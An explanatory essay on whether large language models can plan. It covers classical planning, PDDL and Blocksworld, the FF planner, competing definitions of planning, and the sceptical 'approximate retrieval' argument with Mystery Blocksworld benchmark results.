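# Whether language models can plan

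## What is a planning problem, and how is one normally solved?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Researchers in artificial intelligence disagree about whether these models can plan, which means working out a sequence of permitted actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. Researchers in a field called automated planning have built software to do this since long before language models existed. That field has supplied the test problems, the scoring and many of the people on both sides of the dispute.

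### States, actions and plans

A planning problem consists of a starting situation, a set of allowed actions and a goal. Planning researchers describe a situation, or state, as a list of the facts that are true in it, for example that block C is on block A. Anything missing from the list counts as false, so the writer of a problem doesn't have to list every false fact (Ewing and Greenwald, 2026, *Planning with PDDL*). An action has preconditions, which are the facts that must be true before it can be taken, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The goal is also a list of facts, usually a short one that leaves other facts unspecified.

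Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, write this down in sets. An action *o* has a set of preconditions pre(*o*), a set of facts it adds, add(*o*), and a set it deletes, del(*o*). If every member of pre(*o*) is in the current state *S*, the action leads to the new state

(*S* ∪ add(*o*)) \ del(*o*),

which is the old list with the added facts put in and the deleted facts struck out. If a precondition is missing, the result is undefined: the action simply cannot happen. A plan is a sequence of actions that can all happen in their order and that ends in a state containing every goal fact. The formalism assumes that actions always have their stated effects and that the starting state holds no surprises. Researchers call problems of this kind classical planning problems.

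The standard notation for planning problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues devised in 1998 for the International Planning Competition. A PDDL description has two files. One defines the domain, meaning the kinds of object and the action rules that a family of problems shares. The other lists the objects, the starting state and the goal of one problem.

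The domain that turns up most often in this debate is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table, one block at a time. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, concede that it has little practical significance and call it by far the most frequent example in the planning literature since the 1960s, because it is clear and simple. Its rule for picking a block up from the table looks like this in PDDL:

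```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (ontable ?x) (clear ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (ontable ?x))
               (not (clear ?x))
               (not (handempty))))
```

The first line names the action. The second introduces a variable, ?x, that can stand for any block. The third gives the preconditions: the block is on the table, it is clear (nothing is on top of it), and the hand is empty. The remaining lines give the effects. The hand now holds the block and is no longer empty. The block is no longer on the table, and it no longer counts as clear, so another block can't be stacked on it while it is being held.

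Three more actions complete the domain. In the version that Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave to language models, the full set of rules amounts to this:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | holding x | x on table, x clear, hand empty |
| put-down x | holding x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | holding x |
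| stack x on y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |
| unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |

### A problem with three blocks

Suppose block C sits on block A, and A and B are both on the table. The goal has two parts, or subgoals: A on B, and B on C. The finished tower therefore has C at the bottom, B in the middle and A on top.

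To achieve the subgoal "A on B" first, the hand unstacks C, which is in the way, puts it on the table, picks up A and stacks it on B. These four actions achieve the subgoal. But A is now on top of B, so the hand cannot pick up B and place it on C without first taking A off again.

Starting with "B on C" works no better. B and C are both clear, so two actions put B on C. A is now at the bottom of a tower, under C and B. To free A, the hand must take B off C, which undoes the subgoal just achieved.

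The plan that works begins on one subgoal, leaves it, completes the other, and then returns:

1. unstack C from A
2. put down C
3. pick up B
4. stack B on C
5. pick up A
6. stack A on B

No shorter plan exists. Each of the three blocks has to move at least once, and every move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to set it down.

Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who identified it in his doctoral research (Sussman (1973), in *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*). Planning programs of the early 1970s that finished one subgoal before starting the next failed on it. It is an example of subgoal interaction, in which the steps that achieve one part of a goal undo or block what another part needs. Combining a correct plan for putting A on B with a correct plan for putting B on C does not produce a correct plan for both, so the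 planner also has to work out how the steps fit together.

### Why planners search

Three blocks allow only 13 arrangements: six with a single tower, six with a pair and a loose block, and one with every block on the table. Anyone can draw all 13 and trace a route, but this soon becomes impractical as blocks are added. The number of ways to arrange *n* blocks in *k* towers is (*n*!/*k*!) × C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. For five blocks, the sum over one to five towers is 120 + 240 + 120 + 20 + 1 = 501. Helmert (2025), in *B3. State-Space Search*, lists the same total for five blocks, 58,941,091 for ten, and about 589 quadrillion for eighteen. These counts exclude states in which the hand is holding a block.

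A planner can take a shortcut in Blocksworld by putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. The work grows only in proportion to the number of blocks, but the plan may be longer than necessary. Helmert lists finding a shortest plan as NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids explosive growth in effort in the worst cases.

A classical planner has to accept any problem written in PDDL, including problems from domains its programmers never saw, so it searches instead of relying on tricks of this sort. It starts from the initial state, generates the states that the possible actions lead to, evaluates them, picks a promising one and continues from there. It evaluates states with a heuristic, a quickly computed estimate of how far a state is from the goal. A good heuristic lets the planner skip most of those millions of states.

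FF, the planner that Hoffmann and Nebel describe, outperformed every other fully automatic system at a planning competition in 2000. Its heuristic estimates the distance to the goal by ignoring all the "becomes false" effects of actions, so that facts, once true, stay true. The planner then finds a plan for this easier, relaxed problem and counts the actions. In the three-block example, the relaxed plan has five: unstack C from A, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B. The plan doesn't include putting C down, because under the relaxed rules the hand stays empty even while it holds a block. The estimate of five is close to the true distance of six, and FF computes it without searching through the real states.

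The heuristic can also mislead. From the starting state only two actions are possible, unstacking C or picking up B. Unstacking C is the right move and leaves five more actions. Picking up B leaves seven, because B must go back to the table first. Yet the shortest relaxed plan has five actions after unstacking C and only four after picking up B, so the heuristic favours the wrong move. It does not capture the interaction that makes the problem awkward. With B in the hand, the relaxed rules permit stacking B on C and then lifting C out from under it, because C still counts as clear.

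So the search has to make up for the heuristic's errors. FF searches one action ahead, then two, then three, until it reaches a state with a better estimate than the current one, and continues from there. The estimates are also rough because FF's relaxed plan may not be the shortest one. Finding the shortest is NP-hard, as *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) recounts, so FF uses one it can compute quickly. This compromise has worked well, and *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) describes a later planner that uses the same kind of estimate.

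### Checking a plan, and what a planner guarantees

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A plan validator starts from the initial state and goes through the actions in order, testing each action's preconditions and applying its effects, then compares the final state with the goal. It doesn't have to choose actions, so it needs no heuristic. Valmeekam and colleagues used a validator called VAL to check plans by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. One plan began by unstacking a red block from an orange one while a yellow block was on top of the red one. VAL rejected the plan at step 1 and reported the unmet precondition, which was that the red block must be clear.

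Researchers compare planners partly on whether they are sound and complete. A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A complete planner may still run out of time or memory on a large problem. FF combines a fast search with a slower, complete one. The fast search can fail in domains with dead ends, which are states from which the goal can no longer be reached, as in a puzzle where a box can get stuck in a corner. Blocksworld has no dead ends because the hand can reverse any move. When the fast search fails, FF starts again from scratch with the slower method.

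Researchers also distinguish two standards for the plan itself. Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, while optimal planning requires one with the fewest actions, or with the lowest total cost if actions have different costs. In the three-block example, stacking A on B too early, taking it off again and then proceeding correctly takes ten actions instead of six. That plan is valid, so it meets the satisficing standard but not the optimal one.

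Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) point out in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that a language model guarantees neither soundness nor completeness. To address the lack of soundness, they checked every plan with VAL, an external validator, and discarded the invalid ones. This makes the score trustworthy, although the model itself is still not sound.

### How a language model writes

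The models in this debate are autoregressive, which means they write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model takes all the text so far, including the user's request and its own output, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It selects one, usually a likely one, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. The computation is governed by numbers called weights. During training on an enormous body of writing, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next receives a higher probability.

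When such a model is asked for a plan in the three-block example, it writes "unstack", then "C", and so on. Unlike FF, this procedure has no table of action rules, no list of states still to explore and no step that tests a precondition. If anything like this happens, it happens in the computation that produces the next token or in the text the model has already written.

That second possibility is why intermediate tokens matter. These are the tokens a model writes before its answer, often called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. A model can write that C is now on the table and A is clear, propose a next action, identify a conflict and write a different action. Since each new token depends on all the earlier ones, this text can influence the eventual plan. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 intermediate tokens on a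 single planning problem.

Models of the early 2020s produced notes of this kind mainly when a user asked for them. A reasoning model has been trained further to write them before answering, mostly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises with known results or coding exercises with tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, writing intermediate tokens and then an answer, and the program checks each answer. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make token sequences that ended in correct answers more probable and those that ended in wrong answers less probable. Over many rounds, the model learns to produce intermediate text that tends to end in a correct answer. The checking program could equally be a plan validator.

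The simplest form of this recipe rewards only the final answer, not the intermediate text, so a muddled trace that ends in a valid plan gets the same reward as a careful one. The training therefore doesn't ensure that the trace faithfully records how the model reached its answer, even when it reads like someone weighing alternatives.

Planning researchers who have tested language models draw opposite conclusions. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that autoregressive language models cannot plan by themselves and are more likely retrieving approximate plans from their training text. Corrêa and colleagues argue that the newest models might finally be able to plan, since the best of them solved more competition-style problems than the strongest classical planners in the comparison.

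## What must a system do to count as planning?

Kambhampati et al. and Corrêa et al. agree on whether a given plan is valid, because a validator can check it, but they disagree on whether the system that produced it was planning. Researchers judge planning by at least four criteria: what plans a system produces, how it arrives at them, what its internal state contains, and what it can guarantee. A system can meet some of these criteria and fail others, so two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same results and both be right by their own definitions.

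### Valid plans for new problems

By the outcome criterion, a system plans if it produces valid plans for problems it has not seen before. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) defends a version of this criterion. The researchers trained a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on learned weights, to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. The network had no explicit model of the rules and no built-in search procedure, yet after a billion steps of training it solved 99% of the test levels. Many definitions of planning require explicit look-ahead with a model, which would exclude this network. Guez and colleagues asked how such definitions should apply to a network that had learned to imitate a planning procedure almost perfectly, and they chose a criterion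 that does not depend on a system's inner workings.

One behavioural criterion for planning has three parts. A planner should cope with new situations drawn from a range too large to memorise, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to think before acting. This criterion is harder to meet than one that requires only a high score on familiar problems.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) applied the same approach to language models. The researchers described tasks in ordinary English and checked every action against a hidden PDDL model, so a run that reached the goal through an impossible step counted as a failure. They also included tasks that no plan could solve, which their systems recognised less than 10% of the time. The four models they used included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which newer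 models have long overtaken, so this figure is a poor guide to the best systems of 2026. The result still exposes a gap in the outcome criterion, because a system could produce a valid plan for every solvable problem and never recognise an unsolvable one, though most people would expect a planner to recognise at least some.

### Comparing alternatives

Cognitive scientists tend to define planning by what happens before a decision. The glossary of *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) defines it as making a decision by mentally simulating where possible courses of action would lead and selecting the one with the highest expected value. Under this definition, a system must have more than one option, predict what each would bring about, and choose based on those predictions.

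Planning by simulation is usually contrasted with model-free choice, in which a person or an animal relies on how actions turned out earlier in the same or similar situations. Model-free choice is quick but needs that earlier experience. Simulation is slow and takes a lot of computation, but it can find a good action in an entirely new situation. When Kambhampati and colleagues describe language models as retrieving plans, they are in effect saying that the models rely on past experience.

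The requirement of the highest expected value is too strict if taken literally. It would exclude FF, which stops at the first valid plan it finds, even though nobody in automated planning doubts that FF plans. A more usable version of the process criterion requires the system to search, which means generating several possible courses of action, evaluating where they lead and choosing among them.

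In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) loosened the definition in another way. Earlier work on game-playing systems had required an explicit world model, a component that predicts what situation an action will lead to. Bush and colleagues require only that the system form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences in some way, and use them to guide its actions.

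Any process criterion is hard to apply from outside. Kuperwajs and colleagues call planning inherently unobservable. Psychologists mostly infer it by fitting computational models to people's choices and checking which predicts those choices best.

### A plan inside the system

Researchers can also look for planning inside a neural network, because they can record and edit its activations, the numbers that make up its internal state. Under the representation criterion, a system plans if an observer can read its future actions from its present state, and if changing that state changes the actions to match.

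Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, put this precisely. A plan, for them, is simply a sequence of future actions. Let *z*ₜ be the network's state now, *s*ₖ a situation it might be in later, and *m* a simple statistical model. The network has what they call a causally represented plan if it meets two conditions:

- Prediction: *a*ₖ ≈ *m*(*z*ₜ, *s*ₖ), meaning that *m* recovers the action *a*ₖ that the network will take later, with sufficient accuracy on average.
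- Causality: editing *z*ₜ changes the later actions in the way that *m* predicts.

The model *m* must be simple, because a powerful one might compute the plan itself instead of reading it from the network. The causality condition is there because a network can carry information it never uses.

Taufeeque and colleagues define search separately. A system searches if it comes up with more than one plan, finished or unfinished, predicts how each would turn out and picks the one it rates best. A network can therefore have a plan without having searched for it. They reported that their Sokoban network did this, though they had low confidence that search was absent. Bush and colleagues saw a strong resemblance to search in a network of the same design.

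*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) says that a model engages in latent planning when an internal representation causes it to write a specific later word or concept and also shapes the text before it so that the word fits. If the later word is "accountant", for example, the representation should make the model write "an" before it instead of "a". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by suppressing the representation of the later word and letting the model continue writing. The model counts as planning if the next token changes, at least one token on the way to the later word changes, and the word itself disappears. If suppression only affects the output just before the word is due, the paper calls it improvisation.

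A model does not count as planning just because a later word can be read from its activations. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) treats such readable information as the weaker notion of latent planning and applies the stricter notion only to places in the network where an intervention changes the output.

Even the strict tests require much less than a planning problem does. The later word is often only a few tokens away, and the model doesn't have to satisfy any preconditions to reach it. A model could pass such a test with the word "accountant" and still fail to solve a block-stacking problem with three blocks.

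### A guarantee

Under the guarantee criterion, a system plans only if it is sound, meaning that every plan it returns is valid. A stricter version also requires it to be complete, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists. Planning researchers are used to software that comes with proofs of both properties, and *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation* states them as claims about every possible problem. A model that returns valid plans for 999 problems out of 1,000 and an invalid plan for the other is not sound, despite its excellent score.

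Kambhampati and colleagues rely on this standard when they object that language models cannot guarantee that they will produce correct plans or check plans correctly. They divide planning into having the relevant knowledge, such as what the actions do and what usually works, and assembling it into a plan that can be executed, with the interactions between subgoals resolved. They accept that language models have much of this knowledge, but argue that people mistake it for an executable plan, especially with something like a "wedding plan", which nobody intends to execute line by line and in which an impossible step can go unnoticed.

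However, requiring a guarantee is too strict as a definition of planning. It would exclude FF's fast search, which is incomplete, and all human planners, since none is sound. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), which tests planning programs written by language models, reports that soundness matters for performance while completeness is not always necessary. It makes more sense to use guarantees to judge whether anyone can rely on the plans, which is a separate question from whether the system is planning.

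### Five hard cases

The criteria come apart most clearly on systems that plan in some respects and not in others.

| Case | Valid plans for new problems? | Compares alternatives? | Plan readable and alterable? | Guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A giant table of correct plans | Yes, within the table's range | No | Yes, once it has looked up an entry | Yes, within the table's range |
| A robot that goes north every day, with no wish to reach the pole | No | No | Arguably | No |
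| A recipe: put every block on the table, then build | Yes, in one domain | No | Yes | Yes, in one domain |
| A program that searches but usually runs out of time | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| A person following a written outline | No | No | Yes, if the paper counts as part of the system | No |

A table listing a plan from every arrangement of ten blocks to every other would need about 3.5 quadrillion entries, but no test with ten blocks could distinguish it from a planner. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block describes a similar machine, which answers questions as an intelligent person would but has no intelligence. He uses it to argue for what he calls psychologism, the view that two systems could be identical in everything they do and would do, yet differ in intelligence because they process information differently. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that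 the machine's behaviour alone would reveal that it lacks intelligence. For planning, this reply works against any table that someone could build, since the table would fail on problems with more blocks than it covers, as a ten-block table would with eleven. The reply is less convincing against an imaginary table that covers every problem.

The table also shows a weakness in Taufeeque and colleagues' definition. Once the table has looked up an entry, its future actions can be read from that entry, and editing the entry changes them, so under this definition it has a causally represented plan. Hanna and Ameisen require the later item to shape what leads up to it, but editing the table's last action leaves all the earlier ones unchanged. By their standard the table has no plan of its own, which seems the better conclusion.

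Suppose one robot walks a mile north each day with no destination, and a second does the same because it is trying to reach the pole. On open ground, an observer could not tell them apart, but they would behave differently if they met an obstacle or were asked to go somewhere else. If the aimless robot stores "north" as a setting, an observer can predict all its later moves from that setting and redirect them by changing it. The aimless robot therefore meets both of Taufeeque and colleagues' conditions as stated, even though it has no representation of where the walk is supposed to end.

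Recipes are the most awkward case for anyone who says planning requires a guarantee that the plan will work, because a recipe can have that guarantee without any search. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a program for each of 13 domains that would solve every legitimate problem in it. In a domain called Spanner, the strategy is to pick up all the spanners on the way from the shed to the gate, then tighten each loose nut with a different one. The researchers outlined the strategies and defined which problems were legitimate. The model then tried to prove that each program always works, and Lean, a proof-checking program, accepted the proofs for 12 of the 13, including Blocksworld. For the remaining domain, Transport, the program solved every problem in two standard test sets, but the model could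 not prove that it always would, so it meets the outcome criterion as well as the others do but not the guarantee criterion.

None of these programs compares alternatives when it receives a problem, but their tables and recipes may hold the results of planning done earlier by a person or a system. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes decision-time planning, in which a system uses a model of its environment while it is acting, from background planning, in which it uses the model beforehand to improve itself. Reasoning models make vast numbers of attempts during training, so when they answer a problem, they might be searching for a solution or using what worked in training.

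A program that tries every sequence of one action, then every sequence of two, and so on, is planning, though it plans badly. It is sound, and complete if it has unlimited time, but given a problem with eighteen blocks and an hour to solve it, it will almost certainly return nothing. Nainani and colleagues similarly describe the base version of a small Google model as planning less effectively than the version with further training. Low scores are therefore weak evidence that a system doesn't plan, though they are good evidence that nobody should depend on it.

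A person given an outline to follow is carrying out a plan, and starts planning only when a step turns out to be impossible and they have to find a way around it. A reasoning model writes its own outline first, so whether it planned depends on what happened while it was writing that outline.

The process criterion comes closest to ordinary usage in all five cases, counting only the poor searcher as planning. Its drawback is that it gives no credit for planning to the perfect imitator that Guez and colleagues described, however good the imitator's plans are, though this may not matter to someone who only needs the plans.

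### Planning by degrees

A yes-or-no verdict also hides large differences in how much planning a system does. Systems differ in how far ahead they plan. Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming requires looking one word ahead, while Taufeeque and colleagues could read some of their network's moves about 50 steps in advance. The level of detail varies independently of this distance. A couple may plan a wedding a year ahead and have nothing more specific than a venue and a guest list.

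Systems also differ in how many options they consider. With *K* options at each of *N* decisions there are *K*ᴺ possible sequences, so three options and ten decisions give 59,049. Nobody evaluates every sequence when *K* and *N* are large. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a proposed shortcut called plan-until-habit, in which a person simulates a few steps and then relies on values learned from past experience for everything further off. FF similarly searches a few actions ahead and uses a rough estimate beyond that. Such a system both retrieves and plans within a single decision, so it is not very useful to ask which of the two it "really" does.

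A plan may also be written down or exist only in a system's activations, and a system may stick to its first plan or revise it. Bush and colleagues show their network dropping a route that turns out to be blocked and forming a longer one, which is more than just carrying out its first plan. Evidence about one of these differences doesn't settle the others. A model that chooses a rhyme before writing the line has shown that it can plan over a short horizon, perhaps with only one option, but it might be very bad at revising a forty-step plan.

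### Which system is on trial?

"The model" can mean three different things here. The narrowest is a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. Kambhampati and colleagues mean this when they argue that a system which takes constant time to produce each token cannot be reasoning in a principled way. They give the example of asking a language model whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements. No method is guaranteed to finish answering this type of question, yet the model will reply yes or no as quickly as it would to an easy one.

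A model that writes intermediate tokens can spend longer on a harder problem, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did when it reached its token limit. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipate this and reply that prompting or training a model to reason step by step changes the original prompt or training. That is true, but it is an odd reason to exclude the result, because a reasoning model produces these tokens itself and they are part of how it reaches an answer.

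The broadest definition of the system includes tools. If a language model passes a problem to the planner FF and reports the plan, the combination has planned, but FF did the searching. In LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati and colleagues recommend, a language model proposes plans and external checkers accept or criticise them. The checkers ensure soundness, but completeness depends on whether the model ever proposes a plan that works. Stein and colleagues' programs are a stranger case because, once a language model has written them, they run without one.

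Adding tools doesn't always help. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested the same models offline and online. Offline, a system read the task and returned a complete plan. Online, it acted step by step, could inspect the current state at any time, and failed as soon as it tried an impossible action. The researchers prove that, with enough steps allowed, the online version is never harder, because a system can always fetch the task description, work out the whole plan and then execute it. Yet the best success rate on solvable tasks fell from 78% offline to 40% online, and the online systems mostly acted without inspecting the current state.

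To settle whether language models can plan, it makes sense to evaluate the model together with its intermediate tokens but without outside software. A single forward pass produces only one token, which is too little to be a plan, and testing a model with a classical planner attached tells us little about the model itself. Someone deciding whether to deploy a system, however, has to judge the whole system, including its tools.

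| Criterion | What counts as evidence | Who leans on it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: valid plans for new problems | Validated plans for problems unlike those in training, including larger ones | Mainly optimists, such as Corrêa and colleagues; sceptics too, when models scored badly in 2023 |
| Process: generates alternatives, evaluates them and chooses | Signs that the system compared several courses of action and that the comparison decided the outcome | Sceptics, who hold that retrieval can yield the same plans; some optimists, who point to reasoning traces |
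| Representation: a future plan is readable and alterable | Interventions on the internal state that change later actions as predicted | Mainly optimists, drawing on work such as that of Hanna and Ameisen |
| Guarantee: sound, and perhaps complete | A proof, or for soundness alone a reliable external checker | Sceptics, above all Kambhampati and colleagues |

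## What is the argument that language models retrieve plans rather than make them?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, has argued since 2022 that language models only appear to plan. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, compares them to n-gram models, an older type of program that predicts each word from the *n* − 1 words before it. He estimates that the model behind the original ChatGPT was roughly a 3001-gram model. He calls this kind of prediction approximate retrieval. Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, mixing pieces of many texts. It can therefore write new sentences, and it can also garble one that appeared many times in its training text. Asked for a plan, it produces something that resembles the plans in its training text, and the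 new plan may or may not work.

The case that he and his colleagues built on experiments runs as follows:

1. Solving a planning problem takes both knowledge of the domain and the assembly of that knowledge into a plan whose steps don't undo or block one another.
2. Language models have picked up much of the knowledge from text. This alone can yield a plausible plan, and occasionally a valid one, without any assembly.
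3. Renaming the objects and actions in a problem leaves the work of assembly unchanged but removes the familiar words on which retrieval depends.
4. When researchers renamed Blocksworld problems, the models' scores collapsed.
5. So the models had solved the original problems by retrieval, not by assembling plans.

The conclusion needs one more assumption, which Valmeekam and colleagues state in a parenthesis: reasoning, unlike pattern matching, should survive a change of names.

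### Who did the assembling?

The sceptics were partly responding to claims of success. In 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a method in which a language model sees worked examples and then alternates short written thoughts with actions in the same style. They tested it on AlfWorld, a text game about household chores in which a simulator reports the result of each action. *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) reports success rates on 134 of these tasks of 70.9% for PaLM-540B, a Google model, and 78.4% for a version of GPT-3. In 2023, a team led by Yao introduced Tree of Thoughts, in which a model proposes several possible next steps and rates them, and a program explores the promising ones. Its tests included the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers.

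Kambhampati and colleagues reply that in these experiments either something other than the model assembled the plan, or the task required no assembly. Many household chores have a single subgoal, and a wrong move in the simulated house only wastes time. In the Game of 24, a few lines of ordinary code can check every answer. They add that Tree of Thoughts uses prompts written specially for each problem, and they see no deeper connection between the method and search. That last remark seems too harsh. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) themselves list Tree of Thoughts among systems that run a common search algorithm with a language model as the heuristic. By that description, the method does involve search, though an ordinary program conducts it.

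Users can assemble the plan themselves without noticing. Kambhampati compares a user who keeps correcting a chatbot to the questioners of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to their unconscious cues. A user who knows what a correct plan looks like and says "try again" until one appears has chosen the plan themselves.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested the diagnosis on ReAct. If the written thoughts help a model plan, replacing those in the examples with a stock phrase that has no information about the task should lower its score. GPT-4's score rose from 23.3% to 36.6%, and the scores of two versions of GPT-3.5 changed by less than four percentage points. But Claude Opus, the best of the four models with ordinary ReAct prompts, fell from 56.6% to 30%. Verma and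 colleagues conclude that the content of the thoughts has little influence, which doesn't fit the Claude result. They attribute ReAct's success to examples that closely resemble the task. In their first trials, examples of moving one object did not prepare a model to move two, although the second task is mostly the first one repeated.

The neat division between knowledge and assembly also has a problem. Valmeekam and colleagues rechecked GPT-4's Blocksworld plans under relaxed rules that ignore the preconditions of actions and their "becomes false" effects. Under these rules no step can interfere with another, so a plan fails only if it leaves out an action that would make part of the goal true. More plans passed, as the sceptics expected, but about 39% still failed. In 2023, then, GPT-4 had trouble with more than the interactions between subgoals, since for many problems it left out steps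 that the goal required.

### Mystery Blocksworld

Kambhampati's group began testing GPT-3 on planning problems in the summer of 2022 and released a benchmark, which it later enlarged. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) describes about 26,250 prompts based on 600 Blocksworld problems and 285 Logistics problems. In Logistics, trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. Each prompt explains the rules in plain English and usually gives a solved example. A program translates the model's answer into PDDL, and a validator checks it.

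PlanBench has eight kinds of test. A model may have to find a plan, find an optimal one, judge a plan it is given, or predict where a series of actions leads. It may also have to recover from an unexpected event, reuse part of an earlier plan, extend a pattern to a new problem, or recognise a reworded goal. The easiest tests show how much a model depends on the example it is given. InstructGPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2022, solved 467 of 600 problems when the example was the same problem with its goals in a different order, so it could succeed by copying the example's plan. It solved 41 when the problem was new. GPT-4 solved 461 of the reordered problems and 206 of the new ones.

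The benchmark also contains renamed versions of its domains. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", the fact that a block is on the table becomes "planet", and the fact that the hand is empty becomes "harmony". The prompt still explains all the rules using the new names. Another version uses random strings of letters and digits as names. Drew McDermott, one of the creators of PDDL, had introduced renamed domains at the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the planners didn't rely on tricks for particular domains. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, because it treats names as arbitrary labels.

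It made an enormous difference to language models. In the 2023 study by Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 Blocksworld problems without an example, 1 of 600 with misleading names and none with random ones. Kambhampati and colleagues extended the comparison in 2024 to newer models:

| Problems solved out of 600 | Ordinary names, no example | Misleading names, no example | Ordinary names, one example | Misleading names, one example |
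|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 206 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 241 | 1 | 138 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 0 | 170 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 205 | 0 | 76 | 15 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 0 | 289 | 8 |

Claude 3 Opus is the most telling case, because it solved 146 more of the ordinary problems than GPT-4 but none of the renamed ones. If that lead came from better planning, some of it should have carried over. The effect of solved examples fits the sceptical account less well. All five of these models did worse on ordinary problems after seeing one, though GPT-4 only slightly, which is odd if models succeed mainly by imitating the example in front of them. A sixth model, Gemini Pro, improved from 3 problems to 68.

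Kambhampati and colleagues also report that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid on average. The rate ranged from about 35% in ordinary Blocksworld to almost zero in the renamed versions. Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people one ordinary Blocksworld problem each, and 39 found a valid plan. The problems had only three to five blocks.

The renaming result no longer holds for the best models, so premise 4 now describes an earlier generation.

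### What else does renaming change?

Premise 3 assumes that renaming removes the cues for retrieval and does no other harm. But "attack" and "feast" have strong associations from the model's training data, and these may interfere with how it applies the rules in the prompt. A model that can plan might then fail because of what "attack" usually means.

The version with random strings was a fair test of this objection, since random strings have no misleading meanings. GPT-4 did no better on it, solving none of the 600 problems without an example and 12 with one, compared with 1 and 26 under misleading names. Interference from English meanings therefore can't have been the main cause of the sharp drop in performance. But random strings add another difficulty, because a model has to process each one as several meaningless tokens and reproduce it exactly, so neither version isolates the effect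 of removing retrieval cues.

The sceptics' own work on checking plans gives a stronger reason to doubt premise 3. Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether proposed plans were valid. It wrongly rejected 24 of 155 valid plans in ordinary Blocksworld and 100 of 103 in Mystery Blocksworld. Checking a plan only requires applying the stated rules one step at a time. Renaming seems to have disrupted this more basic ability, and a system that can't apply the rules will fail at planning regardless of its other abilities.

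Another result supports this. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 an example that wrote out the state before and after every action, its score on the misleading version rose from 26 to 54 out of 600. On ordinary problems, the same help raised the score only from 206 to 214. Keeping track of unfamiliar facts was evidently part of the difficulty, though the score on the misleading version was still very low.

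The sceptics can answer that planning in an unfamiliar domain means working from whatever rules one is given, and that a system whose grasp of the rules depends on familiar words will fail its users. This is a good reason not to rely on such a system, but it doesn't show that the system retrieves plans rather than making them. GPT-4 might have been making plans in ordinary Blocksworld, where it could follow the rules, and failing in Mystery Blocksworld because it couldn't follow them.

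### Can a model recognise a correct answer?

A system that searches has to evaluate what it finds. In 2023, many optimists expected language models to improve their answers by criticising them, because checking an answer is usually easier than producing one. Kambhampati's group doubted that checking is easier for language models. If a model retrieves its judgements the same way it retrieves its answers, there is no reason to expect it to be better at checking answers than at producing them.

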